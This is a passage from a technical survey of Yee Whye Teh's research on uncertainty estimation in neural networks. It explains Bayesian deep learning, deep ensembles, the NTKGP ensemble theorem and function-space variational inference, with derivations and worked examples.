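# Yee Whye Teh on uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles

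## What predictive uncertainty is and how Teh came to work on it

Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a model is about its output for a given input. A doctor using a program that grades eye scans, for example, needs to know how far to trust the probability it gives for each diagnosis. Yee Whye Teh, a statistician and machine-learning researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, has co-written a series of papers on estimating this uncertainty in neural networks, two of which are central. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) proves that a small change in training turns each member of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks into a draw from a Bayesian posterior. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, including Teh, 2023) frames Bayesian inference in terms of the functions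 a network can compute instead of its weights, and reports better uncertainty estimates than a wide range of other methods.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A neural-network classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the probability of the right class on the training data but does little to constrain the network's output on other inputs. Suppose a network has learned a boundary between cats and dogs. Its probabilities cover only those two classes, with no option for "none of these". A photograph of a lorry that falls far on the cat side of the boundary gets a large cat score, and so a cat probability near one.

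*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which Teh also co-wrote, gives a toy example. Two features, x₁ and x₂, both follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier ignores x₂, so it makes the same prediction for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), even though 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. Whether this is a fault depends on what x₂ measures and can't be determined from the training labels. Somebody should look at a medical reading that extreme, but the classifier would be right to ignore x₂ if it were the temperature on a distant planet.

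Predictive uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data could remove, and labelled pictures of lorries would solve the lorry problem. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, so a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the network has seen. The boundary between them depends on what one measures. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance to an onlooker but a mechanics problem that can be learned from data to someone who records how the coin leaves the hand. The spread of a softmax output reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty, according to van Amersfoort and colleagues, which is why an ordinary network gives so little warning on unfamiliar inputs.

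### Averaging over many networks

Bayesian inference gets at epistemic uncertainty by keeping many settings of the weights in play. It starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution over the weights θ before any data arrive, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior p(θ | D) given the training data D. The prediction for a new input x* is then the posterior predictive:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

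In words, every setting of the weights makes its own prediction, and the formula averages these, weighting each by its posterior probability.

Take a posterior with just two equally probable settings. For some picture, one gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05. The average is 0.5. Had both settings given 0.5, the average would be the same, but for a different reason. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, tells the cases apart. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 in both. The individual predictions have an average entropy of only 0.20 when the settings disagree, and the difference, 0.49, measures the disagreement. When both settings give 0.5, the difference is zero and the remaining uncertainty looks aleatoric. As data accumulate the posterior narrows, and in the limit of infinite data epistemic uncertainty vanishes, in the textbook account that the survey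 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) follows. (That account assumes that some setting of the weights fits the truth, an assumption that matters later.)

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a network with a probability distribution over its weights, updated by data. The integral has no closed form for such a network, so practical BNNs approximate it. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and searches for the member q closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The search amounts to maximising

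$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)),$$

where the first term rewards fit to the data and the second penalises distance from the prior. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI), the commonest version, treats every weight as an independent Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. This makes the computation feasible at the price of ignoring all correlation between weights.

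A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained on the same data from independent random starting weights. It does not use a prior or posterior. The ensemble is uncertain where its members disagree. Five networks take five times as much compute to train and run as one, and five times as much storage.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariance given by a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior can be computed exactly, and with the usual kernels the uncertainty returns to its prior level away from the data, as one would want in a network. However, the computing time for exact inference grows with the cube of the number of data points. GPs appear in both central papers, in one through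 a theorem about infinitely wide networks and in the other through a Gaussian approximation to a network's outputs.

### How to score uncertainty

The simplest score is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over a test set. The penalty is 0.11 when the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 when it gave 0.01, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Because this single number reflects both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy, researchers also report other scores.

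Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. If a model makes only 100 predictions, all at 90% confidence, and 80 are right, the ECE is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. If it makes another 100 at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap in that bin is zero and the ECE falls to 0.05. A model with a low ECE is not necessarily a good one. In *Uncertainty Estimation*, an Oxford doctoral thesis with Teh in its acknowledgements, van Amersfoort (2022) points out that a classifier giving every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated on a balanced dataset.

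Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs drawn from a different source than the training data. To test whether a model can detect them, researchers train it on one dataset, such as photographs of clothing, then test it on a mix of that dataset's test images and images from another dataset, such as handwritten digits. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen digit a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clothing image. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

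Another check is to keep only the predictions above a confidence threshold and see whether the error rate falls as the threshold rises. Selective prediction applies this idea by referring the cases with the lowest confidence to a person and scoring the model on the rest.

Calibration on familiar data and detection of unfamiliar data are different properties, and a model can have either without the other. The cat-and-dog network may be right about 90% of the pets it classifies with 90% confidence and still classify the lorry with 99% confidence. Halving every confidence figure from a model that separates garments from digits perfectly would ruin its calibration but leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. ECE cannot be computed for the lorry, since neither "cat" nor "dog" is right. Van Amersfoort therefore lists calibration and detection as separate requirements. A better ECE on ordinary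 test images is not evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar ones.

### Teh's route to the problem

Teh took his doctorate at the University of Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and went on to posts in statistics and computational neuroscience. An early attempt to join the Bayesian and large-scale traditions was Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. Their complaint was that large datasets had left Bayesian methods behind, partly because the standard sampling algorithms needed a pass over all the data at every step. Ordinary training avoids this by estimating the gradient from a small batch. Welling and Teh kept the small batches and added noise:

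$$\Delta\theta_t=\frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(\theta_t)+\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log p(x_{ti}\mid\theta_t)\Big)+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim N(0,\epsilon_t)$$

Here N is the size of the dataset, n the size of the batch and ε_t a step size that shrinks towards zero. The error from using a batch has a variance proportional to ε_t², whereas the added noise η_t has variance ε_t. The batch error therefore dominates early on, when the steps are large, and the procedure behaves like ordinary training. Later the added noise dominates, and the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at its peak. The experiments used small models, among them a logistic regression with 123 features. The method was also "not a silver bullet", in Welling and Teh's words, since crossing the posterior once takes on the order of N/n steps, a full pass through the data.

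By the time he gave his Breiman Lecture at NeurIPS 2017, *On Bayesian Deep Learning and Deep Bayesian Learning*, Teh (2017) was treating Bayesian learning and deep learning as perspectives to be brought together. In the abstract, he calls Bayesian reasoning one of the theoretical pillars of machine learning and writes that deep learning had "completely transformed the field". His slides list Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Charles Blundell as collaborators, and the two published the deep-ensemble method with Alexander Pritzel that year.

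Deep ensembles became the standard that new methods were measured against, and in 2020 Teh co-wrote two papers that tried to improve on them from opposite directions. In one, van Amersfoort, Teh and colleagues introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which replaces the ensemble with one network and one pass. The network maps an input to a list of features, and each class has a centroid, a running average of the features of its training examples. DUQ predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty, so it can treat an input far from every centroid as belonging to none of the classes. The method can fail through what they call feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. To discourage this, they added a penalty that keeps the size of the output's gradient with respect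 to the input close to a fixed value.

DUQ, trained on images of clothing, distinguished them from images of digits with an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 86.1% for a five-member deep ensemble. The ensemble did slightly better at distinguishing CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from street-view house numbers, scoring 93.3% to DUQ's 92.7%. DUQ ran about four times faster at test time, but a training epoch took almost as long as the ensemble's (103 seconds against 105). Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation of the penalty was speculative and that DUQ had no formal way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

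The idea of estimating uncertainty from a single network's features has lasted better than DUQ itself. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and colleagues beat DUQ using an ordinary softmax network with a suitably constrained feature space and a simple density estimate fitted afterwards. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to train to reasonable quality with a larger network on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and needed a different constraint and careful tuning.

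The other 2020 paper, *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, made the ensemble more varied. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) trained a pool of networks with different architectures, then built an ensemble by repeatedly adding the network that most reduced the ensemble's validation loss. On one reduced version of ImageNet, this ensemble had lower error, negative log-likelihood and ECE than a deep ensemble built from the best of 15,625 candidate architectures. Its members were weaker on average, but disagreement between them compensated for this.

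### The puzzle of 2020

None of this explained why deep ensembles worked. They had no principled Bayesian justification, He and colleagues noted, yet they outperformed the BNNs of the day on uncertainty and on robustness to OOD data. Stanislav Fort and colleagues suggested that networks trained from independent random starts compute different functions, while a typical approximate BNN explores the neighbourhood of a single solution. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued that a deep ensemble approximates the posterior predictive, perhaps better than the methods presented as Bayesian approximations. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) likewise treats the success of ensembles as consistent with the Bayesian view. The explanations are compatible, because an average over several distinct solutions may come closer to the posterior predictive integral than a careful average around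 one.

The two central papers approach the puzzle differently, one through deep ensembles and the other through BNNs. Bobby He and colleagues started from an earlier result by Jaehoon Lee and colleagues that, in the infinite-width limit, a standard deep ensemble trained on squared error does not sample from a GP posterior. They corrected this by adding a random, untrainable function to each ensemble member. Rudner and colleagues suspected that BNNs fall short because a prior over weights is a poor way to express what one knows about a task.

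### The dispute over cost and scale

The networks in both papers are small by present standards. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper with 25 signatories including Teh, Rudner and Welling, argued that Bayesian methods also have a place in much larger networks. Language models give wrong answers with great confidence, and a model with reliable estimates of its epistemic uncertainty could hand such cases to a person. Bayesian methods should also help where data are scarce, as in fine-tuning a large model for a narrow task, or where each new label costs money.

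In the same paper, Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that exact inference typically takes too much computation, that adoption has been "sluggish", and that whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform deep ensembles remains an open question. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a far more thorough sampling method, often does outperform them, but it requires much more computation. The paper cites approximations that need little computation and reuse an ordinary training run. Still, Papamarkou and colleagues concede that unless estimating uncertainty takes no more computation than a plain prediction, using that computation for a more accurate model "might be a more prudent option".

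Van Amersfoort observed in 2022 that practitioners with a fixed budget had so far always chosen to use a larger model rather than be more Bayesian. He thought this was unfortunate, because the risk of overfitting grows with model size and larger models therefore stand to gain more from Bayesian treatment.

Two preprints from late 2026 suggest that the amount of computation is only part of the difficulty. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) treat full Bayesian inference over the weights as infeasible. They instead fit a Gaussian around one trained network, using only the few directions in weight space where the loss curves most sharply. Under the standard posterior, the variance in those directions shrinks as the training set grows. For a network of about a million weights predicting the strength of concrete, nominal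 90% intervals covered only about 60% of held-out cases, even with 50 directions. Dividing the loss by the number of data points brought coverage to the target with only three directions. But they chose the number of directions by checking coverage on those same cases, and the rescaled posterior is no longer the standard Bayesian one. Highfield (2026), a co-author of Coveney's, acknowledges in *How Science Works*, a sympathetic account, that no one has shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

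Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. If no setting of the weights can express the truth, all the networks in the family share some error, which does not show up as disagreement between them. Good calibration does not rule out such an error either. A language model that ignores the context and always predicts words by their overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how both the visible part of epistemic uncertainty (disagreement) and the hidden part (shared error) shrink as language models grow. In one family whose members differ only in their random seed, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the disagreement by about 31% and the hidden part by about 42%. The exact figures depend on an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach, but the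 hidden part fell faster in every family they fitted.

Ensembles therefore capture a growing share of large models' epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also find that, as scale increases, an ensemble becomes competitive with a single model that has the same total number of parameters, which weakens the case for always choosing the single model. Training one model most of the way and then branching it into several saves compute but loses much of the benefit, because members that branch later disagree less.

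## What is proved about ensembles of very wide networks

How much the members of an ensemble disagree depends on how they start and how training changes them. Exact formulas for both are known for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, but not for ordinary networks. He and colleagues used these formulas to derive their result.

### Two kernels

The output of a single-output network f(x, θ) is a sum of contributions from all the units in the last hidden layer. If the weights θ are drawn at random, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian as the layers widen. The random network therefore becomes a draw from a GP with mean zero and covariance K, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

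A different kernel governs training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta),\,\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta)\rangle$$

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small step in the weights that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. In an ordinary network, the NTK depends on the current weights. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that, with suitably scaled weights, the NTK in the infinite-width limit is the same for every random start and stays constant throughout training.

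The NTK is a sum over all the weights, so it splits by layer. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so its gradient with respect to them is the activity of the last hidden layer, and the inner product of those activities is K. Therefore Θ = K + Θ^{≤L}, where Θ^{≤L} comes from the L hidden layers and makes the NTK the larger kernel.

### Why a standard ensemble is not a posterior

Write X for the training inputs, Y for their targets and Θ_{xX} for the kernel between a test input x and the training inputs. Gradient descent on squared error with very small steps, at rate η, changes the output at x as follows:

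$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta_{xX}\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big)$$

Each error on the training data moves the output at x in proportion to the kernel between the two inputs. With a constant Θ this is a linear differential equation. The training errors decay exponentially to zero, and the trained network is

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where f₀ is the network at its random start. A linearised network, which replaces f by its first-order expansion around the initial weights, gives the same formula. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that a wide network follows its linearisation all the way through training. With so many weights, each has to move only slightly to fit the data, so the gradient hardly changes.

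The only random quantity left is f₀, which has mean zero and covariance K. Averaging over random starts gives the mean and covariance of an infinitely large ensemble. With A_x as shorthand for Θ_{xX}Θ_{XX}^{-1}, they are

$$\mu(x)=A_xY,\qquad \Sigma(x,x')=K_{xx'}-A_xK_{Xx'}-K_{xX}A_{x'}^{\top}+A_xK_{XX}A_{x'}^{\top}.$$

A GP with prior kernel k and noiseless data has posterior mean k_{xX}k_{XX}^{-1}Y and posterior covariance k_{xx'} − k_{xX}k_{XX}^{-1}k_{Xx'}. The ensemble's mean has this form with k = Θ, but its covariance does not have the corresponding form for any k unless K and Θ are multiples of each other. This is because the members initially vary according to K, while training corrects them according to Θ. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) also concludes that the trained ensemble's GP has no posterior interpretation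 as it stands.

Lee and colleagues had noticed that freezing the hidden layers and training only the last one avoids this problem. The kernel that governs training is then K, the same kernel that describes the networks at initialization, and each trained network is a draw from the NNGP posterior. However, the hidden layers learn nothing, and the resulting uncertainty omits their contribution. The popular shortcut of putting a Bayesian linear model on top of an ordinary trained network has the same omission. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) finds that this shortcut underestimates epistemic uncertainty compared with a GP whose kernel is the NTK.

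### The repair

He and colleagues kept all the layers trainable and changed the start instead. A standard network begins with covariance K and lacks the part Θ^{≤L}, so they added a random function with exactly that covariance:

$$\tilde f(x,\theta_t)=f(x,\theta_t)+\delta(x),\qquad \delta(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\,\theta^*$$

Here θ* is a second, independent draw of the initial weights with its last layer set to zero. The function δ stays fixed during training.

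They prove in Proposition 1 that in the infinite-width limit δ is a draw from a GP with kernel Θ^{≤L}, independent of f₀. For a given θ₀, δ(x) is a weighted sum of the independent Gaussian numbers in θ*, so it is Gaussian, and its covariance is the hidden layers' contribution to the network's own NTK. In the limit that contribution no longer depends on θ₀, so δ is independent of f₀. The covariances of independent functions add, so f₀ + δ has covariance K + Θ^{≤L} = Θ.

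Since δ contains nothing trainable, it leaves the gradient of the network unchanged, and Θ still governs training. The start now matches the training. Putting Θ in place of K in the formula for Σ collapses it to

$$\Theta_{xx'}-\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx'},$$

which is the posterior covariance of a GP with prior kernel Θ. This is their Corollary 1: each trained member is an exact draw from that posterior, and an ensemble of such members, the NTKGP ensemble, approximates the posterior predictive by averaging draws.

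### Noisy targets, training and cost

So far the network fits every target exactly, which is wrong for noisy data. To handle noise, He and colleagues used randomised priors, which Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer introduced in 2018 for reinforcement learning. Each ensemble member trains on its own noisy copy of the targets, with a penalty that pulls it towards a random draw from the prior.

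An example with one weight shows why this works. Let w have a standard Gaussian prior, and let a single measurement y equal w plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. If we draw w₀ from the prior and ε from the noise distribution, the w that minimises (y + ε − w)² + (w − w₀)² is (y + ε + w₀)/2. For fixed y, this has mean y/2 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the same as the posterior. Without the extra noise ε, the variance would be only 1/4.

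The argument needs a model that is linear in its weights, as a wide network is near its start. But randomised priors on their own still begin with covariance K, so they inherit the mismatch of the standard ensemble. The full procedure for each member of an NTKGP ensemble is:

1. Add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the training targets, and keep this noise fixed.
2. Draw initial weights θ₀ and a second set independently, and set the last layer of the second set to zero to get θ*.
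3. Define δ from θ₀ and θ*.
4. Train f + δ on the noisy targets with squared error, scaled by 1/(2σ²), plus a penalty on the squared distance of the weights from θ₀, which counts each weight's movement relative to its initial variance.

Tim Pearce and colleagues had earlier pulled each member's weights towards a separate random draw, a method that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes as anchored ensembling. Bobby He and colleagues instead pulled them towards the member's initial weights, because the linear approximation holds only near those weights and because this avoids storing a second set. They also give a version that trains the linearised network itself. Its members are exact posterior draws at any width, with the finite network's own NTK as the prior kernel, but the model is then only linear in its weights.

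Computing δ(x) takes one Jacobian-vector product, which requires about as much computation as three ordinary forward passes. On a fixed training set, a program can compute δ once and store the values, and the backward pass requires no more computation than usual. He et al. therefore call the overhead negligible. A deployed system would still need the equivalent of about four forward passes per member for each new input, instead of one, unless its developers distilled the ensemble into a network that needs less computation. Each member also stores three sets of weights (the trained weights, θ₀ and θ*) instead of the usual one.

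### How much wider the predictions become

Proposition 2 states that, at every input, the NTKGP ensemble's variance is at least that of the standard ensemble, which is at least that of the NNGP posterior. With noisy targets, the same ordering holds with randomised priors in place of the standard ensemble.

For example, suppose there is one noiseless training point, with target y, and one test point. Suppose also that K is 1 at each point and 0.5 between them, and Θ is 2 at each point and 0.7 between them. For a standard ensemble, A_x = 0.7/2 = 0.35, so at the test point its mean is 0.35y and its variance is 1 − 2(0.35)(0.5) + 0.35² = 0.7725. The NTKGP ensemble's variance there is 2 − 0.7²/2 = 1.755.

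| Ensemble | Covariance at the start | Kernel in training | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (NNGP posterior) | K | K | 0.5y | 0.75 |
| Standard deep ensemble | K | Θ | 0.35y | 0.7725 |
| NTKGP ensemble | Θ | Θ | 0.35y | 1.755 |

The repair more than doubles the variance but does not change the mean, because δ averages to zero over members. It therefore cannot make the average prediction more accurate in the limit of many members, and with few members it can make that prediction less accurate. Across ensembles of five, the average prediction has variance 1.755/5 = 0.351 with NTKGP members, compared with 0.155 with standard members.

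He and colleagues tested the theory on finite-width networks with a small regression problem. The true function was y = x sin x, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 20 training points in two clusters, leaving gaps where predictions should be uncertain. Each ensemble had 20 members with two hidden layers of 512 units and an activation function for which both kernels have exact formulas. The NTKGP and randomised-prior ensembles both came close to the mean of the exact NTKGP posterior, but only the NTKGP ensemble matched its variance. The others were more confident, and were overconfident away from the data. In smaller ensembles, the NTKGP mean was further from the exact mean than the randomised-prior mean was, as expected from the arithmetic above, but the NTKGP variance still matched well.

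This confirms that 512 units are enough for the theory to describe an easy one-dimensional problem. It also shows that the other methods are overconfident on this one function, but not that they are overconfident in general.

### What the theorem leaves open

Whether wider intervals are better calibrated depends on the true function. Suppose, in the worked case, that the true function is a draw from the GP with kernel K, so that it looks like an untrained network. The error of the prediction 0.35y then has variance 0.7725, the same as the standard ensemble's predictive variance. Averaged over possible datasets, the ensemble's 95% intervals would contain the truth 95% of the time, while the NTKGP intervals would be too wide and contain it 99.7% of the time. If the true function were instead a draw from the GP with kernel Θ, the NTKGP intervals would have the correct coverage and the standard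 ones would contain the truth only about 81% of the time. The posterior in Corollary 1 is correct for its prior, but nobody chose that prior because it described the task. He and colleagues acknowledge that, because real models are always misspecified, there is no general rule for when the more cautious prediction is better. They expected it to help when the test data differ from the training data, and they tested this with flight-delay and image experiments.

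The scale of the initial weights matters for the same reason. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) examines linear models with 60 inputs and 20 data points, where K and Θ are multiples of each other and the mismatch does not arise. It shows that even in these models, the ensemble's variance away from the data equals the true Bayesian variance only if the initialisation has the same scale as the prior.

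The 2020 paper also left a gap in the proof. Lee and colleagues proved their linearisation result for plain squared error, and their proof relies on the training error falling exponentially to zero. With a pull towards the initial weights, it does not fall to zero. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) point out that He and colleagues, among others, had assumed that the network stays close to its linearisation. They then proved that it does, by showing that the gradient of the penalised loss decays exponentially. At width n, the network and its linearisation differ by order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Their theorem is about networks without δ, but training f + δ on Y is the same as training f on Y − δ(X), so it should carry over.

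Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also show that a single very wide network can give the mean of the NTKGP posterior, though the variance still requires an ensemble. Subtracting the network's initial function from its output removes the randomness, and the network then converges to the posterior mean.

Squared error is a more serious restriction, since most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the correct class. He and colleagues handled classification by treating class labels as numerical targets and rescaling the outputs into probabilities afterwards. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the theory of wide networks to cross-entropy. With a penalty on the weights, each trained network corresponds to the peak of a posterior whose prior mean depends on the network's random initial weights. The spread of these peaks across random initial weights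 still differs from Bayesian uncertainty, so a problem similar to the one He and colleagues fixed for squared error also arises in ordinary classification.

The infinite-width limit also rules out feature learning, which gives practical networks much of their strength. The NTK is constant, so the network's internal representation of its inputs never adapts to the task. He and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis belongs to this "lazy learning" regime.

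The theorem leaves out a source of disagreement between ensemble members at finite width. The NTK then differs slightly from one random start to the next, so members that already start from different functions also generalise from the data in different ways. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separated the two effects. The part of the variance that involves random kernels shrinks in proportion to 1/width, but it still contributed noticeably at fairly large widths. To isolate the kernels' effect in trained networks, they subtracted each member's initial function from its output. To isolate the effect of the initial function, they gave all members the same initial weights and added a different untrained network to each.

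Whether the initial functions or the random kernels were more useful depended on the data. In ensembles trained on handwritten digits, the initial functions alone detected pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 98.8%, against 92.4% for the random kernels alone and 97.4% for an ordinary ensemble. In linearised networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the random kernels were better than the initial functions at detecting street-view house numbers (56.7% against 51.0%) but worse at detecting pictures of scenes (69.3% against 76.4%). The NTKGP repair increases only the variation in the initial functions, so these results do not suggest that it will help on every kind of unfamiliar input.

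Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) are more critical of ensemble variance in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They studied models with random, fixed hidden features and a trained last layer, with more features than data points. The variance across an ensemble of such models equals the expected squared difference between the predictions of one member and an infinitely wide model. It therefore measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, which is generally not a Bayesian quantity. If the features are Gaussian, the ensemble variance is proportional to the posterior variance of a GP. With 200 features of a common non-Gaussian kind and six data points, the two variances differed substantially.

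This does not contradict Corollary 1. The last layer in Dern and colleagues' models starts from zero, so there is no random initial function. All the variance comes from the random features, and it vanishes at infinite width. A practical ensemble has variance from both the random initial function and the random features, and we cannot tell from its members' disagreement how much comes from each.

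### Are deep ensembles Bayesian already?

Andrew Gordon Wilson would say that standard ensembles need no modification. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* he argues that a method is Bayesian because it averages over weights instead of using a single setting. An ensemble does this with networks from separate regions of good solutions, whereas near-identical networks would add little to the average. He grants that methods confined to one region may be preferable for the same amount of computation.

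He and colleagues prove that a standard ensemble, even with infinitely many members, does not converge to the posterior of a GP. Wilson claims that an average over a handful of networks is a good approximation to an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Both can be true. In the worked case, the standard ensemble's variance is 0.7725, which is within 3% of the NNGP posterior's 0.75 but less than half of the NTKGP posterior's 1.755. The ensemble's mean does differ from the NNGP posterior's. The theorem has no bearing on Wilson's separate regions, because the squared error of a linearised network is a convex function of the weights, so all the solutions form one connected region.

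Matching the true posterior exactly may also matter less than it seems to. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for forecasting El Niño, agrees that standard ensembles do not converge to the true posterior, because their members lie only at its peaks. But it cites earlier comparisons in which ensembles with theoretical guarantees of convergence did not beat standard ones.

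More recently, *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) defends standard ensembles as exactly Bayesian by using the data to choose the prior, a practice with a long history in statistics. If the prior can take any form, the observed data are most probable under any prior that puts all its mass on weights with the highest possible likelihood. These weights all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members have all reached the maximum likelihood is one such prior, and averaging its members' predictions is exact Bayesian averaging.

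The mathematics is sound and compatible with He and colleagues' result, which concerns a prior fixed in advance, but it does little to explain why ensembles give good uncertainty estimates. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that such a prior may be too strong, and that their result does not identify the best of the infinitely many possible ones. A single maximum-likelihood network also corresponds to one of these priors, so by this standard it is as Bayesian as the ensemble, even though it expresses no epistemic uncertainty.

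## How the function-space method works and what it approximates

Unlike the NTKGP ensemble, Rudner and colleagues' function-space variational inference (FSVI) is meant to let users put knowledge of the task into the prior. It is called "function-space" because it compares distributions over a network's outputs instead of its weights.

### What a prior on weights leaves out

The usual BNN prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution centred on zero, mainly because this keeps the computation simple. In *FSP-Laplace*, Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) call it "virtually impossible" to formulate a good prior on weights, because the weights have no interpretation. A doctor, for example, may know that a diagnosis should be uncertain when the scan is blurred, but cannot write that down as a distribution over millions of weights.

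A prior on functions can encode such knowledge directly. In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 20 noisy points from a sine wave, using a GP prior that favours periodic functions. Outside the range of the data, the network continued the wave much as the exact GP did, though with slightly less uncertainty. A BNN with an ordinary weight prior could not fit the 20 points.

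A second problem with weights is that many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) show in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* that this redundancy pushes MFVI back towards its prior. Their simplest model predicts the average of K weights, with a prior scaled so that the average has the same variance for every K. If that variance is 1 and one measurement arrives with noise variance 0.01, Bayes' rule reduces the variance of the average to 0.0099. The best mean-field approximation matches this with one weight, but gives 0.5 with 100 weights and 0.99 with 10,000.

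The measurement fixes only the average, so under the true posterior the weights can still vary widely as long as their changes cancel. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this cancellation. They can reduce the uncertainty in the average only by narrowing the distribution of every weight, and each narrowed distribution adds to the KL divergence from the prior.

### The objective

FSVI charges for changes to the function instead. It maximises

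$$\mathcal F(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(y_D\mid f(X_D;\theta))]-\mathrm{KL}(q_f\,\|\,p_f),$$

where X_D and y_D are the training inputs and targets, and q_f and p_f are the distributions over functions that result from drawing the weights from the approximate posterior q or the prior p. Only the second term differs from ordinary variational inference.

In the example with 100 weights, suppose the measured value is zero, so the means don't change. If every weight's distribution is narrowed enough to reduce the variance of the average to 0.0099, the KL divergence between the narrowed and original distributions is about 181 for the weights but only 1.81 for the average. Optimizing an exact function-space objective would therefore give the right answer even with independent Gaussian weights.

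When the prior and the approximate posterior use the same architecture, the function-space divergence between them is never larger than the weight-space divergence. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) derive this in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* from the data processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same mapping cannot make them easier to tell apart. So if the weight-space divergence is finite, the function-space divergence is finite too.

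The function-space divergence is still intractable. Sun and colleagues proved that it equals the supremum (the least upper bound) of the divergences between the outputs at every finite set of inputs, and nobody can search all finite sets of images. Even for a single input, there is no usable formula for the output density of a nonlinear network with random weights.

### Three approximations

Rudner and colleagues first replace the network with a linear expansion around its mean weights m:

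$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;m)+J(x)(\theta-m),$$

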